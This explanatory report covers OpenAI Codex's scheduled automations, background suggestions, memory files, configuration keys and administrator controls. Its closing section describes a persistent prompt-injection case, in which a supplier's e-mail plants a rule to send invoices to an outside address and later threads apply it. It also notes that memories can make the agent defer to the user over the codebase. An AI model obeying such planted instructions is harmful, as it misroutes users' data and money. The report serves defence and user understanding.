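At 10:00, Codex finds some small talk in Slack and no new e-mail, and ends without a report. At 10:15, it finds an e-mail from the client asking to move the launch from the 12th to the 14th. The Notion page still lists the 12th, and a designer has mentioned in Slack that she is away on the 14th. Codex reports the request, points out the conflict and drafts a reply. At 10:30, the manager hasn't answered, but the request is already in the thread, so Codex has no reason to raise it again.

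Because the prompt has a line about sources that Codex can't open, Codex should ask for help if the Gmail connection expires. With a vaguer prompt, it might take the missing e-mails to mean that there was no news.

The ban on sending messages is only an instruction to the model, which could fail to follow it. Read-only permission is a firmer limit if a service offers it. The manager should also run the prompt by hand first to check that all three plugins work under her sandbox and approval settings.

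### How often Codex should check

A check scheduled every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day around the clock, compared with 36 times in a nine-hour working day.

| Interval | Runs in 24 hours | Runs in a nine-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96 | 36 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 18 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 9 |
| 3 hours | 8 | 3 |

Standalone automations accept custom schedules in *cron* syntax, a notation for recurring times. For example, `*/15 9-17 * * 1-5` means every 15 minutes from 9:00 to 17:45, Monday to Friday, or 36 runs a day. For thread automations, OpenAI describes intervals in minutes and daily or weekly schedules. The manager could ask Codex to limit the checks to working hours, then review the schedule it saved.

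Quiet runs still use tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), because the model has to read the new messages to decide that none of them matter. In a thread automation, usage can also grow faster than the number of runs, because each run includes the earlier context. Suppose the launch thread starts with 20,000 tokens, each check adds 1,000, and the model reads the whole thread once per run. Over 36 runs, it reads about 1.35 million tokens. Over 96 runs, it reads about 6.5 million, nearly five times as much for less than three times as many checks. Real usage will differ, since Codex shortens long threads and may need several model calls in a single run, but the night-time checks in this example would add a lot of usage while everyone is asleep.

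### When the computer is off

For project automations on a user's own machine, the app has to be running and the project's files have to be on the disk. OpenAI's guide for new users adds that the laptop should be awake. *ChatGPT Codex settings* (2026) recommends the "Prevent sleep while running" setting for longer tasks. This setting keeps the computer awake while Codex is running, but it's unclear whether that includes the gaps between scheduled runs.

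Other updates made local work more convenient without removing this dependence. Since May, people have been able to follow and steer Codex from the ChatGPT mobile app, but Codex still runs on the connected computer. Since 10 November, the desktop app has automatically resumed interrupted local threads when someone reopens it after a crash, but only if the threads were active in the past 24 hours, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

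Users could already rent a computer that stays on. In June, the hosting company DigitalOcean introduced a ready-made remote machine for Codex. *Run Codex in the cloud* (Sigal, 2026) presents it as a way to avoid setting up a server by hand. That month, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, a German startup that runs AI agents in cloud sandboxes (Tech Times, *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Run Codex Coding Agents for Hours*, 2026).

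In September, OpenAI introduced cloud environments that keep a task running when the user's laptop is off, according to the announcement on its community forum, *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026). The user sets up an environment once, with the necessary code, tools and settings, and each new task starts from it. According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), an existing task keeps its saved files, including uncommitted changes and installed tools. A user can therefore leave a task on Friday and continue it on Monday from another computer.

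Coding tasks that start in the cloud no longer require a laptop to stay awake. It's less clear whether the same is true of automations. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the environments as a place for tasks that a person starts and then follows, and did not say that a schedule saved on a laptop would run there. The project manager should assume her checks will stop when she closes her laptop, unless a test shows otherwise.

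She could move part of the job to ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, which are separate from Codex automations. On paid plans, these tasks can run up to once an hour, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. On most of those plans, events can also trigger tasks, such as a new email in Gmail, a new message in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request. Event-triggered tasks run in ChatGPT Work, which uses Codex's agent software on a cloud virtual machine, as the head of Codex explained in an interview covered by 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo*.

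With event triggers, three e-mails from the client would cause at most three runs instead of 36 checks. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Notion isn't among the supported triggers, so the launch plan would still need a scheduled check. That may change, because in September OpenAI also announced support for automations that start from MCP events (凤凰网, *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, 2026). A Notion plugin that sent such events could start a run when someone edits the plan.

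## How does Codex choose the tasks it suggests?

For context-aware suggestions, Codex has to work out for itself what to look for, whereas an automation follows a prompt that the user wrote. OpenAI has published only a few sentences about how Codex does this, and most of the detail comes from users who noticed unexplained activity and looked through Codex's files on their own computers.

### What OpenAI documents

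OpenAI's guide to the app's settings describes the feature in one sentence, saying that suggestions bring up follow-ups and unfinished tasks "when you start or return to Codex". The changelog entry for the April release says much the same. Neither explains what counts as returning, which could mean reopening the app, switching back to its window after an hour in the browser, or starting a new thread. Someone who leaves the app open all week would get very different numbers of suggestions depending on which meaning applies.

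At launch, OpenAI said Codex uses projects, connected plugins and memory to suggest how to start the work day or where to pick up on an earlier project. Suggestions for picking up a project depend mostly on what is already on the computer, such as files and half-finished changes. A good suggestion for the start of the day often depends on messages that arrived overnight, which Codex can see only through plugins.

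OpenAI doesn't say whether "projects" covers saved threads and uncommitted changes, or only a project's files. This matters because Codex creates memories after a delay, so it may have no memory of Friday's last thread when someone opens the app on Monday morning. To suggest finishing that thread, Codex would have to read the thread itself or find traces of the work in the files.

A new user has no earlier threads or memories. In early June, OpenAI added more job roles to the app's setup so that Codex could "tailor first-run suggestions more accurately", according to its changelog. The first suggestions may therefore depend partly on what the user says about their job.

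OpenAI doesn't document how Codex ranks possible tasks. It might calculate a score for each one or have a language model pick. OpenAI also doesn't say which model Codex uses for this, how far back Codex reads in Slack or Gmail, how often it refreshes the list, or whether it learns from suggestions that the user ignores.

### What users found in their logs

On the morning of 29 June 2026, a Windows user noticed that around 20 percent of their five-hour Codex allowance was gone, although they hadn't started a thread or task. They searched the app's local log database and posted the results on OpenAI's community forum as *Codex Desktop background ambient/personalized suggestions appear to consume quota* (2026).

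The app started at around 08:29, and the first suggestion requests followed about a minute later. The user counted 69 requests to the model gpt-5.4 with medium reasoning effort between 08:30 and 09:48, or about one every 68 seconds. The prompt included instructions to give "0 to 3 hyperpersonalized suggestions" for what the user could do with Codex in a particular local project, and to learn about the user's intent and goals by "deeply viewing their connected apps". Similar requests started again at around 10:06.

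The user checked some other explanations, but the automations folder and the database table for agent jobs were both empty. In the log, the requests had the source "system". Their threads didn't appear in the app's sidebar, so the app would have looked idle to someone who hadn't opened the database.

The prompt is the most convincing part of this account, because its wording makes the purpose of the requests clear. The 69 requests could be a few long rounds of suggestions or many short ones, since Codex calls the model again after each action. If the model searches Slack, opens two e-mails and reads several files, one round could easily take ten requests. The user doesn't say how many of the 69 requests contained the suggestion prompt, or how many threads they came from.

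It's also uncertain whether the requests used the whole 20 percent, because the user inferred this from the timing and didn't report how many tokens each request used. Other background work also uses the allowance. The closing reply in the forum thread *Codex credits are draining while idle / not actively used* points out that memory-related work can use credits while Codex looks idle. *Potential Usage Double-Counting* reports that an idle desktop app accounted for about 48 percent of one user's usage while they worked in a code editor. That user suspected an accounting error, but the cause remains unknown.

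A separate forum post, *If your Codex is making unexpected requests*, supports the main finding. The user who wrote it restarted the desktop app and saw many requests, some to GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning effort and others to GPT-5.4 mini with low effort. They thought the suggestions feature probably caused the requests and told others to look for an `ambient-suggestions/` folder among Codex's files. According to this user, Codex turns recent activity into suggestions and puts them on the page for starting a new session.

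This second user had signed in with an API key, so OpenAI charged them for each request instead of deducting it from a subscription's allowance. At launch, OpenAI had announced the April features for people signed in with ChatGPT. If the user identified the cause correctly, suggestions also ran for at least one person outside that group, and each background request added to their bill.

The Windows user asked OpenAI whether the feature was official, what triggered it, whether it counted toward the allowance and how to turn it off. By 24 August, nobody from OpenAI had replied in the thread. A participant in the other discussion recommended the Codex issue tracker on GitHub, where OpenAI's developers sometimes respond.

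OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a fix. No fix appears in OpenAI's release notes from mid-May to the end of October, or in the desktop app updates that Releasebot lists between 27 October and 12 November. OpenAI could still have changed the feature without saying so.

### From opening the app to a list of suggestions

OpenAI's documentation and the two user reports together suggest the following sequence.

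| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The user starts Codex or returns to it | Documented |
| The app sends requests to a model in the background | Reported by users, with log details in one case |
| The model reads information from projects, connected apps and memory | Sources documented, reading process inferred |
| The model proposes zero to three tasks | Inferred from the prompt in one user's log |
| The app saves the proposals on the computer | Inferred from the folder name |
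| The page for a new thread displays them | Reported by one user |
| The user chooses a suggestion or ignores them all | Inferred from OpenAI's description of the feature |

The prompt allows the model to propose nothing, which is sensible when it finds nothing worth doing. It also limits the list to three suggestions, so users can't treat the list as complete. The same limit applies whether someone has five unread Slack messages or 200, so a deadline may be left out because the model selected other tasks.

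As far as the published excerpt shows, the app prompts the model to suggest tasks rather than giving it a list to score. The choice would then depend largely on the model, and two runs on the same morning could produce different results. The app might still filter or reorder the suggestions afterwards.

Saving suggestions would let the app show some as soon as it opens. A model needs time to read through several services, and in the June report it didn't start until about a minute after the app opened. If the app shows saved suggestions in the meantime, the first ones a user sees in the morning could be from the previous day.

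### An example with Slack, Gmail and an unfinished thread

Imagine a developer who maintains an invoicing program. On Friday afternoon, she and Codex worked on a rounding error, but one test was still failing when she went home. On Sunday, the company's accountant e-mailed to ask for corrected March invoices by noon on Wednesday. On Monday at 8:40, a colleague asked in Slack for a new column with customers' tax numbers. The developer has connected Gmail and Slack to Codex, which she opens at 9:00.

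| Source | What Codex could find | Possible suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's thread | One test still fails | Finish the rounding fix |
| Gmail | The accountant needs corrected invoices by Wednesday | Prepare the March invoices and draft a reply |
| Slack | A colleague wants a tax-number column | Add the column to the invoice program |

A simple search could find each of these items, but a language model might also notice how they relate. The developer can't correct the invoices until the rounding fix works, so the fix should come first, even though the accountant's e-mail doesn't mention it. The Slack request is newer but has no deadline, so it can wait.

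That would be a sensible order, but OpenAI hasn't said whether Codex considers deadlines or looks for tasks that depend on each other. The model could instead put the Slack request first because it is the most recent.

The suggestions also depend on which services she has connected. Without Gmail, Codex could still suggest the rounding fix, but it wouldn't know that the fix is urgent. Without Slack, it would miss the request for a new column. If Codex doesn't read old threads when it prepares suggestions, it would have to find the unfinished fix through the changed files or a memory.

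Codex bases each suggestion on what it had read when it made the suggestion. If another developer offers at 9:10 to add the column, or the accountant postpones the deadline, the suggestion may stay on the page until Codex refreshes it. OpenAI doesn't say whether each suggestion links to its source, so the developer may have to find the original message herself before she starts.

### Reading a service and acting in it

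Codex has to read Slack to suggest the new column, but it doesn't need permission to post there. The developer gives Codex access to Slack by connecting it as a plugin. Separate controls determine when Codex has to ask her before acting.

In documentation from March 2026, OpenAI explained that Codex can ask for approval before using an app tool that "advertises" side effects, meaning that the tool is described as changing something, such as by sending a Slack message. Codex always asks if the tool is described as destructive, as one that deletes messages should be. Searching Slack changes nothing, so it wouldn't need approval under this rule. This may be why Codex can look through connected apps in the background without showing the user a request.

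The rule depends on plugin makers describing their tools accurately. If one forgets to mark a tool that changes data, Codex could treat that tool like a search.

ChatGPT has had similar controls since June. According to the release notes, users can have ChatGPT always ask before using a connected app, ask before any change, or ask only before important changes. By September, the default setting for plugins was "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI doesn't explain how these settings affect Codex's background suggestions. With the strictest setting, Codex should arguably have to ask before it reads Gmail to prepare a suggestion, but the developer can't be sure without testing it.

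The sandbox matters less here because it covers commands and files on the developer's computer. A reply to the accountant would go out through the Gmail plugin, where the approval rules for app tools apply.

### Suggesting a task and starting it

When Codex suggests "Prepare the March invoices and draft a reply" to the developer, it may have read the accountant's email, but it hasn't produced an invoice or written back. Several decisions remain before the task is finished.

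| Stage | Who decides | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Codex | It reads the e-mail and proposes the task |
| Starting | The developer | She chooses the suggestion |
| Preparing | Codex, within her sandbox and approval settings | It corrects the invoices and drafts a reply |
| Sending | The developer, if Codex has to ask first | She checks the reply and sends it |

OpenAI describes a similar division of work in its introduction to ChatGPT's plugins. The user asks ChatGPT to find an e-mail, get context from Slack and draft a reply, then edits the reply and sends it. Unlike in this example, Codex comes up with the task itself when it makes a suggestion, but the user can still decline.

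OpenAI doesn't document what happens when a user clicks a suggestion. Codex might put a prompt in the message box for the user to edit, or it might start work immediately. OpenAI does document this for composer predictions, which draft the next message in a thread. Accepting a prediction doesn't send it, so the user can still edit the text.

The difference matters most for people who have given Codex full access to their computer and turned off approvals, because if a click starts the task, that click could be their last decision before Codex changes files.

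A model may process private messages and use part of the user's allowance to produce a suggestion, even if the user ignores it.

### Suggestions in December 2026

Context-aware suggestions probably still exist, since OpenAI didn't announce their removal in its release notes through October. But OpenAI has published little about their current form, and its help page on Work and Codex didn't mention them as of 1 December.

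Some details from June are probably out of date. Both user reports name GPT-5.4, but Codex users can now choose GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI may well have moved the background requests to a newer model and rewritten the prompt. The limit of three suggestions comes from that prompt, so it may have changed too.

Since 14 August, eligible paid users have also been able to see suggestions on ChatGPT's homepage, based on their conversation history and connected tools. These sources resemble the ones Codex uses, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the two features share any software. Codex keeps its history separate from ChatGPT's, so the developer's unfinished thread may not influence what she sees on the ChatGPT homepage.

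One participant in the forum discussion wondered whether Codex's suggestions used the same code as Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepared daily updates without a specific request. OpenAI has ended Pulse. In June, it told Pulse users to schedule a daily briefing instead, so they now have to ask for the updates.

OpenAI says that generating composer predictions doesn't count toward Codex usage limits during the beta, but it hasn't said the same about context-aware suggestions, the feature the Windows user asked about. Users can't rely on the usage figure for an individual chat to find out, because it may leave out some background activity, according to OpenAI's *Reviewing Work and Codex usage and using personal analytics in ChatGPT desktop*.

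Users can test whether Codex uses their allowance in the background by noting how much remains, leaving the app open for an hour without starting anything, and checking again. Repeating the test with suggestions turned off in the Personalization settings would help separate usage by suggestions from usage by other background work, such as writing memories.

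## How can users and administrators control these features?

Users control memory and suggestions mainly through the Personalization page in the desktop app's settings. Codex also reads named settings from a text file, normally `~/.codex/config.toml`. The file offers finer control than the app, and administrators can lock some of its values for a whole organization.

| Goal | Control | What remains |
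|---|---|---|
| Turn memory off | Memories switch, or `memories = false` under `[features]` | The memory files |
| Use memories without adding new threads | `generate_memories = false` | Older threads that can still produce notes |
| Write memories without using them | `use_memories = false` | The memory files |
| Keep one thread out | `/memories` in that thread | The thread |
| Keep out threads that used outside services | `disable_on_external_context = true` | The threads |
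| Correct or delete one memory | Ask Codex | A file containing the request |
| Delete all memories | "Reset all memories" | Threads and settings |
| Stop suggestions | Context-aware suggestions switch | Not documented |
| Disconnect a service | Disconnect the app, or `apps.<id>.enabled = false` | Threads that used it |

### Turning memory on or off

Memory is off by default. Users can turn it on in the app or by adding `memories = true` to the `[features]` section of `config.toml`. Turning it off stops Codex from reading old memories and writing new ones, but it doesn't appear to delete anything, because deletion is a separate command. If the user turns memory back on later, Codex can load the old overview. Someone who wants to delete the notes can reset memory first and then turn it off before starting another task.

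Vaughan also lists a `--no-project-doc` option as a way to keep memories out of a session. In OpenAI's settings, "project doc" means AGENTS.md, so this option would more likely remove the team's written instructions and leave memory running.

### Reading and writing separately

Once memory is on, two keys separately control creating and using memories, and both default to `true`. Setting `generate_memories = false` stops Codex from using newly created threads as material for memories, while `use_memories = false` stops it from adding existing memories to future sessions. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from September 2026, still lists both keys.

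To use existing memories without adding new threads, a user would write:

```toml
[features]
memories = true

[memories]
generate_memories = false
use_memories = true
```

This change affects only new threads. If someone makes it on Wednesday, a thread started on Tuesday keeps its earlier permission, and Codex can still write a note about that thread. Codex checks each thread's own permission rather than `generate_memories`. The code walk-through *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现* lists the checks that Codex makes before it starts the background pipeline, and `generate_memories` isn't among them.

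With this setup, notes that Codex hasn't used for 30 days still expire under the default settings. In the opposite setup, where Codex writes notes but doesn't read them, every note should expire about a month after Codex writes it. This is because Codex counts a note as used when the model cites it, and the model can't cite notes it never sees.

A user may want to keep a whole project, such as work for a client, out of memory. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that a trusted project can have its own `.codex/config.toml`, which overrides the personal file. OpenAI lists the keys that a project file can't change, and the memory keys aren't on that list, so `generate_memories = false` should work in the project file. If the file is in a shared repository, it would also affect colleagues who trust the project.

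Users can also separate clients by changing `CODEX_HOME`, which sets the folder where Codex keeps its local data. Each folder has its own memories, but also its own configuration, so this takes more work to maintain.

### Keeping particular threads out

Typing `/memories` in the app or the terminal opens the controls for the current thread. The user can choose whether the thread may use existing memories and whether Codex may later learn from it. OpenAI says these choices don't change the global settings.

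The walk-through gives a different account of the terminal version, in which the menu saves the user's choices to `config.toml`, so the global setting would change after all. The menu also updates the current thread if the user changed the setting for generating memories. OpenAI may have changed the menu since, but anyone who uses it in the terminal should check the file afterward.

Turning off generation for a thread may help even after Codex has written a note about it, because the consolidation step selects only notes whose threads still have permission. If a user reopens last week's thread and withdraws permission, the next consolidation should leave out its note, and the agent should then remove anything in the shared files that depended on that note alone.

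The key `disable_on_external_context` does this automatically for threads that used MCP tools, web search or tool search (which Codex uses to find a suitable tool among those available). It is off by default. Some older guides use the name `no_memories_if_mcp_or_web_search`, which Codex still accepts.

This key excludes the whole thread, including the parts unrelated to the outside source. If a developer spends two hours tracing a fault and looks up one error message on the web, Codex won't use any of that work for memory. If an earlier note from the same thread is already in the shared files, Codex also tries to remove what came from it.

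With this setting, people who rely on plugins could lose most of their Codex memories. OpenAI's sample configuration refers to a tool group called `mcp__codex_apps`, which suggests that Codex also reaches connected apps through MCP. If so, a thread that checked Slack once would count as having used an outside service. The setting best suits people who do confidential work through plugins or worry about text from strangers ending up in memory.

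### Reserving part of the usage limit

The key `min_rate_limit_remaining_percent` sets how much of the subscription's allowance must remain for Codex to start a round of memory generation. With a value of 40, Codex starts only if at least 40 percent of the allowance is left. The key doesn't limit how much a round uses once it starts, and OpenAI describes it only as a memory setting, so it probably doesn't stop suggestions or automations.

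Vaughan (2026), in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, recommends a higher threshold as a safety margin. He cites a user of Chronicle, the discontinued screen-capture feature, who found that 572 background summaries had used 16 percent of a five-hour allowance overnight. This setting may not have stopped them, since Chronicle ran its own background sessions.

### Correcting or deleting a memory

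The simplest way to change a memory is to tell Codex, for instance "Remember that the invoice project uses pnpm, not npm" or "Forget what you noted about my old laptop." According to the walk-through, Codex then writes a small note to the folder `extensions/ad_hoc/notes/` instead of editing the main memory files, and the consolidation agent merges the change later. Codex should follow the correction immediately in the current thread, but it won't apply in other threads until the merge.

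This works only if `use_memories` is on, because the model receives the instructions for handling these requests together with the memory overview. It also wouldn't receive them for a new user whose overview is empty.

The consolidation agent is instructed never to delete these request files. If a user writes "Forget that Acme is planning a takeover", the agent may remove the fact from the main files, but the request stays in the folder and still contains Acme's name and plans. For confidential information, it's better to describe the memory without repeating it, as in "Remove the client's plans from your notes on the invoice project", and then check what Codex wrote.

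Users can also edit the memory files in a text editor, but OpenAI advises against relying on this as the main form of control. Codex keeps the underlying notes in a database and rebuilds `raw_memories.md` from them at each consolidation, so a sentence deleted from that file can return. The agent may then copy it into the other files again.

Some guides describe more direct commands. In April, Vaughan wrote that `/m_update` saves a fact immediately and `/m_drop` removes memories that match a search. OpenAI's page on memories mentions neither, and the later code walk-through describes the request files instead. Users can rely on these commands only if their version of Codex lists them.

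### Resetting everything

"Reset all memories", in the `/memories` menu, deletes the notes in the database, the records of the background jobs, and the contents of the memory folders, including the files with the user's requests. The command can't delete selectively, and it applies only to the current `CODEX_HOME`, so someone with a laptop and a desktop has to run it on both. If the memory folder is a symbolic link (a pointer to a folder elsewhere), Codex won't clear it.

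A reset deletes the old notes but leaves the threads, their rollouts and all settings in place. Memory stays on, and each old thread can still be used to produce memories. Codex can then process recent threads again as if they were new, so the same facts may return within days.

To prevent this, a user can delete the threads before the reset, or turn memory off afterward until the threads are too old to qualify. OpenAI's configuration reference gives the age limit as 30 days, while the walk-through gives a default of 10, so it is safer to assume 30.

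Vaughan also describes a terminal command, `codex debug clear-memories`, that clears the memory files and the database. It doesn't appear on OpenAI's page on memories, and the menu option has the same effect.

### What happens to notes when a thread is deleted

In the current app, users have to archive a thread before they can delete it. Archiving only hides it from the sidebar. Users can then delete it with the trash icon under Settings > Archived chats, after which nobody can restore it, including OpenAI's support staff.

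According to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, the company removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, with two exceptions. It may keep a chat for security, safety or legal reasons, or if the user allowed training and OpenAI has already separated the chat from the user's account and identity.

The instructions don't mention memories drawn from the thread. Codex looks up a thread's permission when it selects notes for consolidation, so a note may well disappear once its thread is gone. But that depends on what the app deletes from its local database, which OpenAI doesn't explain. A careful user would turn off memory generation for the thread, let Codex consolidate its memories, search the memory files for anything left, and then delete the thread.

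### Stopping suggestions and disconnecting services

Users can turn off suggestions with the context-aware suggestions switch on the Personalization page. OpenAI doesn't say whether the switch also deletes saved suggestions or stops a request that is already running. The sample configuration file has no key for suggestions, so people who manage Codex through `config.toml` have no documented alternative to the switch.

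Turning off memory is not a substitute. It should remove one source of suggestions, but Codex could still use projects and connected services.

Disconnecting an app from the account stops Codex from getting new data from it. Setting `apps.<id>.enabled = false`, where `<id>` is the service's identifier, disables the app in Codex on the computer where the setting is applied. Setting `mcp_servers.<id>.enabled = false` turns off a tool server that the user added separately but keeps its configuration for later.

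Users can also disable a single tool within an app. The project manager in the earlier example, who told Codex not to send messages, could disable Slack's posting tool and leave its search tool on. Codex then could not post through the plugin, even if the model failed to follow her instruction.

None of this removes data Codex has already read. Threads that used the service keep the data they retrieved until the user deletes the threads, and memories based on those threads may also keep some of it.

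### Why required rules belong in AGENTS.md

Suppose a team requires two people to approve every change to its payment code. One developer mentions the rule to Codex, which stores it as a memory. Her colleagues' computers don't have that memory, and hers may lose it if memories are reset, if it goes unused for 30 days, or if the consolidation agent prioritizes something else. If the rule is in the project's AGENTS.md file, everyone who works on the project gets it, and the team can review changes to the file like any other code.

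Before Codex extracts memories from a thread, it removes the text of AGENTS.md so that it doesn't mistake the team's rules for the user's personal preferences. If someone deletes a rule from the file, Codex probably has no copy of it in memory unless people also discussed the rule in a thread.

By default, Codex loads at most 32,768 bytes of AGENTS.md instructions, roughly 5,000 English words, so a rule near the end of a very long file might not reach the model. And a model can fail to follow a rule it receives. The team should therefore also have its code-hosting service block any change to the payment code that lacks two approvals.

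### What stays on the computer and what OpenAI receives

Memories are local files, but OpenAI's models normally write and read them, so Codex sends data to the company's servers. It sends the relevant parts of old threads to create memories. When a later thread uses memory, it sends the overview and any details the model looks up. MacStories describes the same process for notes from Computer History, which replaced Chronicle.

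Threads may not be stored only locally either. OpenAI says in its help pages that if a user is signed in with ChatGPT, it saves chats in their account until the user deletes them. It also warns that messages and task context "may be stored in the cloud" even when work runs locally.

For personal accounts, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces.

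That page is about ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI's page on Codex memories has no training terms. The same rules very likely apply to Codex memories, because OpenAI's instructions for deleting Codex chats refer to the user's choice about training. If they do, a note could become available for training once Codex includes it in a thread, as with Chronicle. IT Brief New Zealand reports the same for Computer History.

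Turning the setting off should protect later threads, but it may not withdraw older ones because there is an exception for chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account.

### Codex memory and ChatGPT memory

Codex and ChatGPT still have separate memories and chat histories, even though both are now in the same desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* state that the 25 June 2026 improvement to ChatGPT's memory for organizations "does not affect Codex memory".

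ChatGPT's memory is tied to the user's account and can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps. Users can correct or delete what ChatGPT remembers on its memory summary page. Deleting something there probably won't change the files in `~/.codex/memories/`, and a Codex reset doesn't affect ChatGPT's memory. A user who has told both products about a former employer has to delete that information from each one separately.

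Computer History is an exception because its notes are available to both ChatGPT and Codex. The two products can therefore share some information without sharing all of their memories.

### What administrators can control

Organizations can manage Codex with two kinds of settings, which OpenAI's *Managed configuration* calls requirements and managed defaults. Users can't override requirements. They can change managed defaults during a session, but Codex restores them the next time it starts.

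Administrators can use a requirement to fix any *feature flag*, the on-off keys in the `[features]` part of the configuration. Since `memories` is one of them, this entry in `requirements.toml` should turn memory off for everyone it covers:

```toml
[features]
memories = false
```

OpenAI's examples cover the browser and computer use but not memory, so administrators should test the entry before they depend on it. The more specific memory keys, such as `disable_on_external_context`, aren't feature flags. An administrator could set them as managed defaults, but users could then change them.

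Business and Enterprise workspaces can distribute their requirements from OpenAI's servers, but if Codex can't download them and has no valid saved copy, it starts without them. Organizations can avoid relying on that download by installing the requirements on each computer, either as a system file or through device-management software.

Group rules can also leave gaps in an administrator's controls. If a user belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first matching rule and doesn't fill in missing settings from the others. For example, if the first rule that matches a contractor restricts the sandbox, a second rule that turns off memory won't apply.

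OpenAI documents no administrator control for context-aware suggestions. Administrators can limit what the suggestions draw on by restricting memory and plugins, but Codex might still make suggestions from the projects on the computer.

Administrators have much more control over plugins. Since 8 October, those in Enterprise and Edu workspaces with role-based permissions have been able to disable a plugin for some roles, let members install it, or install it for them. Business administrators can manage plugins for the whole workspace, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes. Administrators can also limit separately added MCP servers to an approved list, and an empty list disables them all.

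Administrators can also prevent automations from running without approvals by leaving `never` out of `allowed_approval_policies`, the list of approval policies that users may choose. The `allowed_approvals_reviewers` setting determines who may give approval. The value `["user"]` should reserve the decision for a person, while `["auto_review"]` requires the automatic reviewer.

Because Computer History depends on memory, blocking memory in a workspace should also block Computer History. Since 11 September, Enterprise and Edu workspaces have had audit logs of changes made through OpenAI's interface for Codex policies, so administrators can check when someone relaxed a rule.

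## What can go wrong when Codex remembers and acts without being asked?

A memory can be out of date, belong to another project, contain something private, or repeat an instruction that a stranger hid in a document. The first three problems can come up in ordinary use, without an attacker, and Codex's memory controls handle some of them much better than others.

### Memories that are wrong or out of date

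Codex may use a note weeks after writing it, and the project can change in between. If a team moves its test server to a new address, Codex may try the old one, get an error and look for a fault that doesn't exist. The user will probably notice that, but the problem is harder to notice when the old information still works, for instance when Codex runs last year's release script because nobody deleted it.

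Other notes are wrong from the start. For example, a summary may record "I think we're dropping Windows support" as a decision. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes this failure in two other memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and recommends that such products preserve the uncertainty in what users say.

Codex can also give a stored preference more weight than the evidence. Vaughan (2026), in *Memory Over-Personalisation in Codex CLI*, describes this as the agent agreeing with the user instead of the codebase. If a user once blamed the database for a slow page, Codex may keep blaming it. A quick check is to ask Codex which file or measurement supports its answer.

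OpenAI worked on the problem of stale notes before the launch. In a change dated 28 February 2026, which *Agent IDE* reproduces, it added guidance for the model to weigh the risk that a fact has changed against the effort of checking it. If the check is easy, such as opening a local file, Codex should do it. If Codex answers from an older memory instead, it should show where the information came from. When a stored detail turns out to be stale, Codex should update `MEMORY.md` in the same turn, because correcting only the answer leaves the error in place for the next thread. OpenAI based the change on tests of stale memories but gave no results. Later versions save corrections in separate request files, so the instruction to update `MEMORY.md` may have changed.

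During consolidation, the agent uses the age of the notes as "a major heuristic", according to *Memory Writing Agent*. That helps when a newer note contradicts an older one, but there is no newer note if nobody has discussed the test server with Codex since it moved.

### Facts carried into the wrong project

All projects share one memory folder, so a fact from one can affect work in another. If a developer's hobby project allows direct changes to the main branch, Codex might make them in a client's project that requires a review first. The usual sign is that Codex follows a convention that nothing in the current project supports.

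Each thread's summary includes its working directory, so the consolidation agent can label a fact with the project it came from. But the label is only text that a model has to interpret, and it doesn't stop Codex from loading that fact in other projects.

An experiment with another coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, suggests how much such labels help. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful rule and changed only the field that stated which record it applied to. When the field named the wrong record, the agent saved the rule 20 percentage points less often. But after saving the rule, the agent still applied it in 63 percent of cases with one model and 67 percent with another.

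A separate Codex home folder is safer than a label for confidential client work. For ordinary conventions, an AGENTS.md file in each project gives Codex explicit instructions to follow when a memory conflicts with them.

### Private material in a note

A thread about a software fault can easily include a customer's name, an access key or a remark about a colleague's illness. If the model that summarizes the thread classifies such a detail as useful, the detail can end up in the memory files. The user may not find out until it appears in one of Codex's replies in an unrelated thread.

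Secret redaction may catch the access key, but probably not the name or the remark. OpenAI tells users not to store secrets in memories. The redaction applies to the notes Codex generates, so the raw session records may still contain secrets. Someone who copies the whole Codex folder to a colleague could share a password even if no memory file contains one.

The same folder can hold credentials even when memory is turned off. In July, *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that the terminal version saved the user's environment variables to a plain-text file at the start of each session. Codex left out only two harmless variables, and the rest often include keys for cloud services.

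Chronicle, the discontinued screen-capture feature, could pick up private material from anything on the screen. OpenAI warned that other programs could read Chronicle's files, including both the screen captures and the notes.

### Hostile text that comes back in later threads

In a *prompt injection*, an AI model wrongly follows an instruction in a web page, message or file. The attack can do lasting damage in a single thread, for example by deleting a file, but the instruction may disappear from Codex's context when the thread ends. The attacker then has to get the model to read it again.

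Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that an untrusted instruction needs to be saved to memory only once. After that, the agent retrieves it as part of its own knowledge, even if the user has deleted the original message.

In Codex, a false rule could enter memory through a supplier's e-mail that says invoices must always go to a certain outside address. When a developer asks Codex to summarize the e-mail, the text enters the thread through the Gmail plugin. At least six hours later, a model reads the saved thread and misclassifies the sentence as a company rule. The consolidation agent merges the rule into the shared files, which may no longer show that it came from the supplier. The following week, Codex applies the rule in a new thread about invoices.

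The attack can fail at any of these steps. The model that writes the note might leave the sentence out, or the consolidation agent might recognize it as suspicious. But Dash and colleagues point out that when an agent summarizes its history, its instructions often don't require it to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, so it selects whatever seems important.

Codex's rules for forgetting could also help keep a harmful note like the invoice rule in memory, because each use would improve its ranking and restart the 30-day window.

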